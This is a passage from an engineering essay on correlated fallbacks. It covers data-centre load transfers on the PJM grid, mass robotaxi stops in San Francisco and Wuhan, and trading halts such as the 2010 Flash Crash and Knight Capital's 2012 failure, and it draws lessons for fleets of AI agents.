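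The third event was much larger. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's measurements and Dominion's preliminary findings. At 07:56 a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. The line's protection worked as designed, but about 3,800 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in about a minute, and the frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz.

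That was a loss of 3.8% for PJM as a whole and 22% for Dominion's zone, where load dropped from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW. PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. The owners returned their sites to the grid within half an hour.

Dominion's log shows two waves, one of 2,970 MW and another of 1,099 MW about a minute later. PJM says the first group's departure raised the voltage, which made the second group leave. If so, some sites' fallbacks triggered other sites' fallbacks, which is worse than a common trigger because each departure can cause more. But the evidence leaves this uncertain. Both ends of the broken line tried to reconnect again in the 15 seconds before the second wave, so further voltage dips may have caused it. PJM's own readings also show nearly the whole drop almost a minute before the time Dominion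 gives for the second wave. And the two waves add up to 4,069 MW, more than the net fall either company measured.

Sources also differ on how many sites were involved. In *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, Bauer (2025) counts about 60 load points at 25 to 30 substations for the 2024 event. In a report reposted by alchristie in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, the Wall Street Journal counted about 70 data centres for that event and about 40 for the 2025 one. A load point is a place where equipment draws power, which is not necessarily one data centre. The Journal put each loss at under 2,000 MW, consistent with PJM's figure of 1,500 MW. For 2026, neither PJM nor Dominion has said how many sites were involved. Their estimates of the load run from 3,800 to 3,900 MW, but in *Large Load Risk*, an article from the body that oversees reliability in Texas, Henry gives roughly 3,000 MW.

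### One site against sixty

According to NERC's figures for 2024, 1,500 MW of load was lost across 60 load points, an average of 25 MW each, with individual losses ranging from 2 to 85 MW. If the effect on frequency is roughly proportional to the load lost, one average site leaving the grid raises the frequency by 0.047/60 Hz, which is less than a thousandth of a hertz and too small for any operator to notice.

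Sixty sites would still be harmless if they switched independently. If each one switched at random in one minute out of every thousand, three or more would switch in the same minute about once every three weeks, and the grid would typically lose 75 MW of load. The chance of all sixty switching in a given minute would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰. With a common trigger, all sixty can switch together whenever a nearby line fails in a way that sets it off. Testing one site a thousand times would not reveal this risk, because every test would succeed.

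The same arithmetic shows why no owner fixes the problem alone. If one average site had stayed connected in 2024, the loss would have been 1,475 MW instead of 1,500 MW. That owner would have taken on all the added risk to its servers for almost no benefit to the grid.

### The margin that made the events survivable

The grid had enough spare capacity to absorb these losses. Other generators could reduce their output, and neighbouring grids could take some of the surplus. In July 2026, PJM's exports rose from about 2,100 MW to 5,300 MW in half a minute. Dominion could also lower the voltage by switching off capacitors and switching on reactors.

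The condition for a safe mass switch can be written as a limit on a total. If Lᵢ is the load of site i, and M is the surplus that the grid can absorb before generators and operators have had time to respond, then

Σ Lᵢ ≤ M,

where the sum covers all the sites that leave within that time. So the joint recoverable set depends on something outside the agents. Sixty identical sites in identical states may be recoverable on one day and not on another, because M has changed. (Voltage adds a local limit of the same kind, which a cluster of sites can exceed even when the grid as a whole has room.)

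The July 2026 event shows that M was at least 3,800 MW that morning, when PJM was serving nearly 100,000 MW and had plenty of generators running. M would probably be smaller on a mild spring night, because fewer generators run then and, as Savalia points out, a generator already at its minimum output cannot go lower. NERC notes that engineers have traditionally planned the grid to survive the sudden loss of large generators, not the simultaneous loss of this much demand.

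The left side of the inequality is growing. Before the 2026 event, a PJM vice president told the Journal that the company worried about a loss of 3,000 or 5,000 MW, and the loss in that event fell within this range. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) reports that PJM now serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and expects up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. The July event involved a load equal to about 38% of today's total, and the same share of 40,000 MW would be about 15,000 MW. This is not a forecast, because new sites may be further apart and under stricter rules, but M would have to grow about as fast as the total computing load for the grid to stay equally safe.

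SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that NERC examined about 33,000 MW of working data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance.

AI agents that fall back by referring a case to a person rely on a similar margin, the time of the people on duty. Suppose a company runs 600 agents, and each refers one case a day that takes ten minutes to resolve. That is 100 hours of work, which 13 people can do in a normal day if the cases arrive evenly. If a faulty update makes all 600 agents refer their cases at nine in the morning, the same 13 people have the same number of cases to resolve, but the last customer waits until about 4:40 p.m.

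### Riding through the disturbance

The most direct remedy is to require sites to stay connected through short disturbances, which engineers call ride-through. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September, sets these minimum times for low voltage:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
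| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

A site may draw less power during the dip, but it must return to 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The draft also forbids sites to switch to backup power just because they have counted a set number of dips. If equipment limits make a count-based rule unavoidable, the site must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds.

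These numbers would have covered the 2024 event, which had six dips in 82 seconds, each lasting at most 0.066 seconds, about a quarter of the shortest time in the table. PJM also says the requirements it finally proposed would have reduced the impact of the July 2026 event if the sites had followed them.

PJM filed its proposal on 16 November 2026 with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which has to approve it. The rules would take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites would get at least a year to comply. Texas has had a similar rule in force since August 2026. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) points out that the Texas rule exempts sites that were operating, or had approval to connect, by 14 November 2025. Such an exemption leaves out older sites, which caused the problem in Virginia.

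Size limits may leave another gap. PJM's rules start at 50 MW, but the average load point in 2024 lost only 25 MW. Some of these load points would count together as one large site, but others might be counted separately and fall below the limit. Many small sites with the same settings can switch to backup power at the same moment, just as a few large ones can.

Ride-through requires owners to let a disturbance reach further into the building than they do now. Savalia expects them to need fault recorders, tests with the computers running and, in some cases, new firmware or a new design. Savalia also thinks that some existing equipment cannot ride through a disturbance at all. In return, Savalia wants utilities to publish how often and how quickly they reconnect the lines that feed these sites, because owners cannot choose a suitable setting without that information.

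This remedy only partly applies to AI agents. The data centres were healthy and the problem was external and brief, so the right response was to wait. An agent can likewise wait out a short failure of a payment service. But if the trigger is a fault in the model that all the agents share, waiting lets faulty agents keep operating.

### Varied settings

If every owner sets its equipment to switch to backup power at exactly the common minimum, a dip slightly longer than the rule covers will again make all the data centres switch at once. The rule makes mass switches rarer, because only a worse disturbance can cause one, but it doesn't make them smaller.

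Varying the settings makes each loss of load smaller. In 2024, 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip. If a third of that load had waited for three dips in 90 seconds, a third for five and a third for seven, 420 MW would have left after 16 seconds, another 420 MW after 76 seconds, and the rest would have stayed. The largest single loss would have been a third of what it was, and generators would have had a minute to adjust between the two steps.

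Protection engineers set the devices in a single grid so that the one nearest a fault acts first while the others wait, a practice they call grading. Savalia complains that the data centres in a region have no grading between them. None of the current proposals assigns different settings to different sites, although PJM's draft lets each transmission owner set stricter requirements than the minimum, which might produce some variety by accident.

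Grading a region would require one body to see every site's settings and decide which sites leave first. Owners might resist this, since a standard design is cheaper and nobody wants to be in the group that has to wait longest. Work towards letting one body see the settings is under way. In July 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file its first standards for such sites by the end of the year. The standards passed their final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

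NERC's draft standards deal mainly with information. They cover models of each site, operating data, communications, and the coordination of protection settings, and would require owners to document that their models match the equipment in service (NERC, 2026). They do not set minimum ride-through times, which PJM expects to follow in 2027. A NERC working group has proposed the Texas rule as the national baseline, with local changes where studies show they are needed.

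### Staggered return

How quickly sites that switched to backup power should return to the grid depends on how long they were away. After a dip of a few hundredths of a second, generators have barely reacted, so the load should return at once, which is why PJM's draft allows only two seconds. After ten minutes, operators have reduced generation to match the lower demand. If all the sites then reconnect together, the grid has too little electricity, and its frequency and voltage fall.

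The solution is to reconnect the sites in a queue. If sixty 25 MW sites return one at a time, 30 seconds apart, all 1,500 MW is back in half an hour, and generators need to add only 50 MW a minute. NERC found that the return in 2024 caused no significant trouble but warned that an uncontrolled one could. It recommended that grid operators include limits on the speed of reconnection in their agreements with large sites. PJM's November filing does not include such limits, which it plans to develop in early 2027.

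A queue is probably easier to arrange than varied settings, because it doesn't have to work within milliseconds. Operators can run it by telephone if every site has somebody on duty who can switch it back to grid power, and if the owners agree to stay on diesel until their turn. The queue also needs someone with the authority to set the order, and on the grid that is the operator, which can see the total load and knows how much generation is ready.

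## Robotaxi fleets that stop in the road

Unlike the data-centre owners in Virginia, a robotaxi company can see every car in its fleet and send instructions to all of them. Even so, two fleets have blocked roads in large cities. In San Francisco in December 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, waited at dark traffic lights for advice from remote staff who could not keep up with requests. In Wuhan in March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the same evening, some of them on elevated roads. Stopping is a sensible fallback for one car, but its safety depends largely on how many others have stopped too.

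### The minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle must reach when it cannot continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, published by the engineers' association SAE International. California's Department of Motor Vehicles uses the same levels in its rules for commercial service, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Robotaxis are level 4, so they do all the driving within a set area and must reach the minimal risk condition without a human driver. The standard does not specify where the car should stop. The car may pull over, or it may stop in its lane if the fault prevents anything better. For instance, a car that has lost its right-side sensors may be safer staying where it is than crossing two lanes to reach the shoulder.

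For one car, stopping is a good fallback in the Simplex sense. Braking is simple enough for engineers to verify, and a stopped car needs no further decisions to avoid hitting anyone. The main remaining danger is that someone else hits it. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a bill on self-driving cars, cites research in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, though that figure includes crashes in which the self-driving car was moving.

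This danger is small if other drivers can get around the car and somebody soon comes to move it. Both are usually true when only one car in a city stops. When a hundred cars stop, they may block one another's way out, and they all need the same few recovery crews.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistance team to confirm that it may go, and waits for the reply. The remote assistant does not drive the car. As Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains, the assistant sends a signal about the safest action, and the car then typically proceeds.

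Waymo (2026) described what happened next in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., the requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, and cars began waiting at junctions. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

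Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to manually retrieve the car in the rest, 63 or 64 cases according to city officials.

Waymo's cars made over 1,500 stops, an average of about two per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, but that is nearly twice the number of cars in the area. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a Waymo blog post, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made at least three-quarters of those crossings without a long stop.

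The long stops still did damage. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed with the same regulator, lists three cases in which Waymo cars hindered the fire department:

- A car blocked traffic at the burning substation itself, and firefighters had to move it to let other crews in.
- A disabled car held up an ambulance and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes.
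- A car blocked a fire crew on its way to another fire, and a dispatcher who called to have it removed was still on hold minutes later.

SFMTA also found seven cases of Waymo cars blocking public transport, including one that delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes. In all, it identified 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency warns that its records undercount the incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. It also says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

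Most of these reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips but did not clear the junctions, because the cars still had to drive through the same jammed streets to leave. The depots also had power problems. Parking the fleet would probably have been a good joint fallback at 4 p.m., when the cars could still move freely, but by 6 p.m. it was much harder to do.

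### A second line of help that failed with the first

When a Waymo car does not move, emergency services can call a company hotline. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In the end, the mayor contacted the company directly.

One person with no other duties could have answered most of these calls promptly. They totaled 156 minutes over five hours, including time on hold, which is an average of about 0.5 callers on the line at a time. But according to SFCTA, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. A hotline that slows down just when the cars need help breaks Sha's rule that faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part.

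SFMTA describes an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totaling 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo again dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### How a help desk gets overwhelmed

According to the legislative analysis of SB 1246, Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, though it is unclear how many of the cars are on the road at once. At a similar ratio, a team of 10 assistants would cover 400 cars. If each request takes one minute to answer, that team can handle 10 requests a minute.

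Suppose that on a normal day each car sends a request after every 100 minutes of driving, which makes 4 requests a minute across the fleet. If they arrive at random, the standard queueing formula (Erlang C) shows that fewer than one in a hundred has to wait, so the desk looks overstaffed.

Now suppose the traffic lights go out in part of the city. Of the 400 cars, 120 are in that area. Each of them reaches a dark signal after every 5 minutes of driving and sends a request each time. In the first minute, the desk gets 24 requests from these cars and about 3 from the rest. It answers 10, leaving 17 cars waiting.

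The queue eventually stops growing, but only because a waiting car cannot send another request. Let W be the time from a request to its answer, in minutes. The queue settles when cars send requests exactly as fast as the desk can answer them:

120/(5 + W) + 280/(100 + W) = 10.

Solving for W gives about 11 minutes. At any moment, more than 80 of the 120 cars in the dark area are stopped. Nearly 30 of the other 280 are also stopped, even though the traffic lights around them work, because they share the same desk. The assistants are answering two and a half times as many requests as usual, so a manager who tracked only the number of answers would think the desk was performing very well.

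This model ignores traffic, so the real situation was probably worse. A robotaxi that waits at a junction blocks other cars, and the jam can cause the next robotaxi to send a request too. Software agents can block one another in the same way. If an agent reserves stock or locks a file and then waits for a person's approval, every other agent that needs that stock or file has to wait too.

Adding staff is expensive because the desk in the example would need at least 23 assistants to keep up, and about 19 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Sending fewer requests is much cheaper. If the cars requested confirmation at only one dark signal in ten, the total would fall to about 5 requests a minute, which the original 10 assistants could handle.

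Waymo chose the second approach. According to its filing, staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. An internal alert also reports any sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so staff can react sooner. Both measures treat the outage as one event, while previously each car handled its own dark signal separately.

But this removes a safety check. Waymo introduced the confirmations early on "out of an abundance of caution", according to its blog post, and now wants the cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively". Whether this is a good change depends on how often an assistant stopped a car from making a dangerous crossing, and Waymo's filing gives no figure for that.

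### The stop in Wuhan

Wuhan's police began to receive calls at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 about Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of the road. At least 100 cars were affected, according to a traffic officer quoted by Reuters in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. That may have been a tenth or a quarter of the local fleet, because reports of its size differ. Caixin Global (2026) reports over 1,000 cars, while the Hong Kong newspaper 星岛头条 reports about 400 in *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026).

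Passengers could open the doors, but that was little help on a fast road. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* reports that a car carrying a passenger named Lu stopped on an elevated road, with lorries speeding past on both sides. Lu could not reach anyone with the SOS button. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder, but Lu did not dare to walk away and left only after 11 p.m., when the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), another passenger describes an on-screen instruction to stay inside with the seat belt fastened and a promise that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes. The SOS button then worked within seconds, and the passenger got out and left.

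The advice to stay inside the car makes sense if help really is five minutes away, but much less sense when a hundred cars are waiting for the same staff.

Police said nobody was hurt, but accounts differ on whether there were collisions. CNN Portugal's *Deixaram passageiros retidos após imobilização repentina* (2026) reports none, Caixin Global mentions minor ones, and Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars from behind.

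A mass stop on fast roads is worse than the same number of separate stops because each car waits longer to be cleared. Suppose a car stopped in a fast lane has a 1% chance, an invented figure, of being hit in any ten minutes. If a hundred cars stop on a hundred different days and the police clear each one in ten minutes, the expected number of collisions is 1. If all hundred stop together and take an hour each to clear on average, the expected number is 6. The sixfold increase comes from the longer exposure and does not depend on the 1% figure.

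### Why the cars stopped

In a preliminary assessment, the police attributed the incident to a "system failure", which does not explain why the cars stopped. Several other explanations have circulated since.

Unnamed industry insiders told The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that something unexpected had probably triggered a built-in safety check, and they defended the stop as a deliberate protective strategy. HK01 and FintecDaily repeat this account. It is the insiders' interpretation, and nothing suggests they had access to the cars' records.

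*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the large Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a more specific version. It states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy", the procedure for reaching a minimal risk condition. This fits what customer service told passengers that evening, that the network had failed, but the article names no source for its claim.

The third explanation is a preliminary official finding that Baidu engineers, without authorization, ordered the moving cars to stop in order to collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* reports the finding, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters. Investigators were due to finish their final report by the end of May. In September, FintecDaily wrote that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

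An official inquiry should carry more weight than insiders' guesses from the first days, even though NOWnews reports its finding second-hand. But the question remains open, and the remedy depends on the answer. If the cars lost their connection, they need a better local fallback, so that each can reach the shoulder without the cloud. If engineers ordered the stop, the cars may have had nothing wrong with them. The common trigger would then have been a remote stop command, which many people want for controlling AI agents. Baidu would need rules on who can send such a command, how many cars can receive it at once, and whether a car on an elevated road should obey it immediately or pull over first.

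### The permit freeze and the slow restart

Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. In April the government told cities with robotaxis to carry out a full safety review and, as Bloomberg reported at the end of the month, stopped issuing new permits. Gioino (2026), in Fortune, also links the freeze to the Wuhan stop. Companies could not add driverless cars to their fleets, start new trials or expand to new cities, but competitors such as Pony.ai and WeRide continued their existing services. CNN Portugal, citing Bloomberg, reports that the review ended in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again by late July.

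Apollo Go returned to three of Wuhan's outer districts in early August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily found that passengers could get a car in one of them, while in another the app accepted orders but no car was available for a long time. The company avoided the busy centre. The staggered return looks sensible, but it came after four months. Waymo resumed service the day after the blackout, except where the power was still out.

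The difference matters under the stricter definition of a recoverable state, which requires the fallback to eventually hand control back. Waymo could restart quickly because everyone knew the cause and could see when the lights came back on. In Wuhan, the authorities first had to find out what had gone wrong. If people came to depend on robotaxis as they do on buses, four months without them would itself be a serious harm.

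### Is a stopped car safer than one driving blind?

Operators argue that a car should stop when it is unsure of its surroundings, because otherwise it would be driving without good information. This is hard to dispute for a single car at a dark junction, since a needless wait lasts a few minutes and a wrong decision to go could kill someone. Waymo told the regulator that its cars wait for confirmation to avoid entering a junction inappropriately.

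The companies can also point to their safety records. The legislative analysis counts 218 crashes with injuries among all self-driving companies in the United States since federal reporting began in 2021, seven of which caused serious injuries, and two deaths. Waymo alone has driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. Baidu reports over 240 million driverless kilometres. In November 2026 its chief, Robin Li, gave the company's own estimate that Apollo Go's safety record is about ten times that of human drivers, according to the headline of Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). These records are good reasons to want robotaxis on the road, and a rule that made each car less cautious could easily do more harm than an occasional traffic jam.

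But crash records cannot show that it is safe for a whole fleet to stop. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and makes it 40 minutes late, the delay does not count as a crash. Most of those miles were also driven on ordinary days, so they include very few tests of a citywide blackout. Waymo wrote in a blog post that its confirmation procedure had worked during smaller outages, as one would expect if those outages produced no more requests than its staff could handle.

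The operators' argument also leaves out other options. The San Francisco cars could still sense the road, since nearly all of them eventually drove on by themselves. In Wuhan, at least one car reached the shoulder two hours after it had stopped in traffic. Both fleets could have done something between stopping on the spot and carrying on as normal, such as pulling over at the next safe place. A fallback for a whole fleet should use such options while the cars can still move, and stop a car in its lane only if it can do nothing else.

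### Rules for the car and rules for the fleet

China's response mostly concerns the individual car. A mandatory national standard will apply from 1 July 2027 to vehicles at level 3, which need a driver ready to take over, and at level 4. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the standard specifies when and how a car must carry out its minimal risk strategy. A unit of Baidu's Apollo business helped to draft it. According to the July article by 凤凰网, the June draft required a car to find a reasonable course of action by itself when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. This would address both the overloaded desk in San Francisco and the lost connection that may have caused the Wuhan stop, but it would not necessarily prevent a hundred cars from choosing the same reasonable action at the same moment. 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车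 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) describes tests in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads, but mentions none for a whole fleet.

California has gone further towards regulating the fleet as a whole. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that let local emergency officials close an area to self-driving cars by electronic message (emergency geofencing). The company must direct its fleet to leave the area within two minutes of receiving the message. It must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and report when its cars become immobilized. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

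Geofencing works well for a car that can still drive but does little for one that is already stuck. A car waiting for a remote assistant cannot leave until somebody answers or the software lets it move. On the evening of the blackout, San Francisco sent companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid the area of a fire, and at 5:43 p.m. dispatchers were calling Waymo about a car that fully blocked a street nearby. The two-minute limit would not necessarily have helped, because it applies to the company's instruction and not to the car's departure. After comments on the draft, the DMV changed the wording to say that the manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

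The DMV can now also limit the size of a company's fleet in a particular area. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which amounts to a global halt. A limit on fleet size fits the problem better because, as with the limit on the grid, the number of cars that might get stuck together should not exceed the number that staff and recovery crews can clear in time. The DMV can impose such a limit when safety requires it, but the announcement does not say that companies must calculate in advance how many cars can be cleared in time.

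SB 1246, a bill before California's legislature, would require at least one remote assistant for every five robotaxis, as amended in May 2026. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need 600 assistants instead of about 70. A car that blocks a lane would have to be gone within 5 minutes if it can drive and within 30 if it needs a technician or a tow truck. In the example above, the bill would require 80 assistants, who would have handled the blackout easily but been almost entirely idle on every other day.

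The evidence for that ratio is weak. The legislative analysis cites research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person can best supervise five to seven vehicles, but they studied people who watch vehicles continuously. Waymo's assistants answer requests, so the right number of them depends mainly on how many requests can arrive at once. The industry's association objects to a fixed ratio and wants to see how the new DMV rules work first. The analysis also calls a fixed deadline for technicians unrealistic because of traffic. That objection is strongest in a mass stop, when technicians have to drive through the jam that the stopped cars helped cause.

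San Francisco proposed a more flexible approach to the regulator, in which each company would write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, test it in exercises with public agencies, and update it whenever the fleet or service area grows. In Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), two specialists, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, said that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Waymo, however, told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for new passenger-service rules to address, because the company had already identified the needed improvements.

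Those improvements should help in another blackout, but Koopman worries about an earthquake. The cars might lose their mobile connection and encounter blocked roads that the map shows as open, while remote assistants, recovery crews and the fire department are all handling many more urgent calls than usual. Staff could not solve those problems by marking one region of the map as dark. An exercise of the kind San Francisco wants would at least show how many stranded cars the city could clear under those conditions.

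## Trading halts in automated markets

Exchanges have far more practice than robotaxi companies at stopping a whole population of machines. Competing firms run programs that buy and sell in fractions of a second, and each program reacts to prices that the others help to set. Exchanges use circuit breakers to limit the damage when these reactions feed on one another. These are rules that automatically slow or stop trading when prices cross a threshold. The United States introduced its market-wide breaker in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell more than 20% in a day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) cites a count of over 30 countries with trading halts or price limits. Some halts appear to have ended a crash, while others made the next halt more likely.

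### What a halt stops and what it leaves in place

The narrowest kind of halt covers a single share or fund. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains how the American version, Limit Up-Limit Down, worked at the time. Each share had a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes, and nobody could trade outside the band. For large companies, the band was 5% either way during most of the day and 10% near the opening and the close. With a 5% band, a share that had averaged $100 could trade between $95 and $105. If the lowest price any seller would accept fell to $95, or the highest bid rose to $105, and stayed there for more than 15 seconds, every exchange paused trading in that share for at least five minutes.

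In the American stock market, a market-wide halt stops all trading when the S&P 500 index of large companies falls far enough below the previous day's close. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* gives the current thresholds: a 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

A firm can also stop just its own programs with a kill switch, which blocks new orders and usually cancels those still waiting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject erroneous orders and orders that would exceed a preset limit on the firm's capital.

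These halts don't change what anyone owns or owes. Suppose an investor holds $10 million of shares, bought with $3 million of savings and a $7 million loan. The shares fall 7%, to $9.3 million, and trading stops. Bad news arrives during the halt, and the shares reopen 10% lower, at $8.37 million. The investor has lost another $930,000 without any chance to sell, and still owes $7 million.

A kill switch can also interrupt a hedge. A trading firm often buys shares and sells futures (contracts to trade at a set price later) so that a loss on one is offset by a gain on the other. If the switch fires after the firm has bought the shares but before it has sold the futures, the firm is left with all the risk it meant to cancel, so its safest way to stop may involve a few more trades. The same all-or-nothing problem limits command blending in robots.

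Stock exchanges normally restart trading with an auction. They collect orders during the pause without matching any, then find the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose buyers want 500 shares at up to $48 and another 400 at up to $46, while sellers offer 300 shares at $45 or more and another 400 at $47 or more. At $46, only 300 shares would trade, because the other sellers want at least $47. At any price from $47 to $48, 500 would trade, so the auction price falls in that range. Nobody gains by being a millisecond faster, and an order from a buyer who arrives late in the pause still counts.

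### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, an event known as the Flash Crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official report. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-mini futures contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500. Over the same period, all investors reducing their holdings sold a net 80,000 or so contracts, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000.

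At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where these futures trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and prices began to recover, first in the futures and then in SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index. In slides presented later that month, the SEC (2010) also dated the rebound from this pause.

The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices rose. It sold about 45 contracts a second on average, so the pause held back only about 225 of its contracts. The pause therefore probably did not work by holding back sellers. CME Group (2010) credits it with giving traders time to enter, change and cancel orders, which fits the timing, though the exchange had an interest in praising its own safeguard. Because this was a single pause, it is also possible that prices were about to turn anyway.

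The pause covered only the futures. A second shortage of buyers was developing in individual shares, which had no comparable safeguard. In its statement, CME Group called for an end to "stub quotes", placeholder orders at absurd prices such as a penny, because real orders could trade against them. The single-share price bands were a response to this part of the crash.

An advisory committee that reviewed the events concluded that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A program can easily recheck its prices in five seconds, but a person can barely read a headline in that time.

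### Knight Capital's return to the old code

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost control of a trading program, and an attempt to fix it made things worse. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

Knight's router was a program that split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The firm wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme that began that day. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, the firm had moved the counter that tracked when a Power Peg order was complete, without testing whether the function still worked.

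A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, whose check for when to stop no longer worked.

Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers. Those servers also still had Power Peg, and flagged orders were still coming in, so the servers began to fail in the same way. In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

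The standard fallback for faulty software is to return to the last version that worked, and some designs for AI agents rely on a similar rollback. In Simplex terms, when Knight's staff restored the old code, they handed control to a fallback without knowing its recoverable set. The old code was safe only if no order carried the flag, and that morning the orders for the new programme carried it.

Disconnecting the router from the market was a safer fallback, but Knight had no procedure for stopping the router when it behaved abnormally. The SEC found that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

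An automatic limit would have been much quicker than the technicians. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, plus $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes, so a working limit would probably have stopped the router within seconds.

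Knight still held the positions after its orders stopped, and it lost over $460 million on them. Pressing a kill switch after ten minutes would have left it with fewer shares, but someone would still have had to decide how to sell them.

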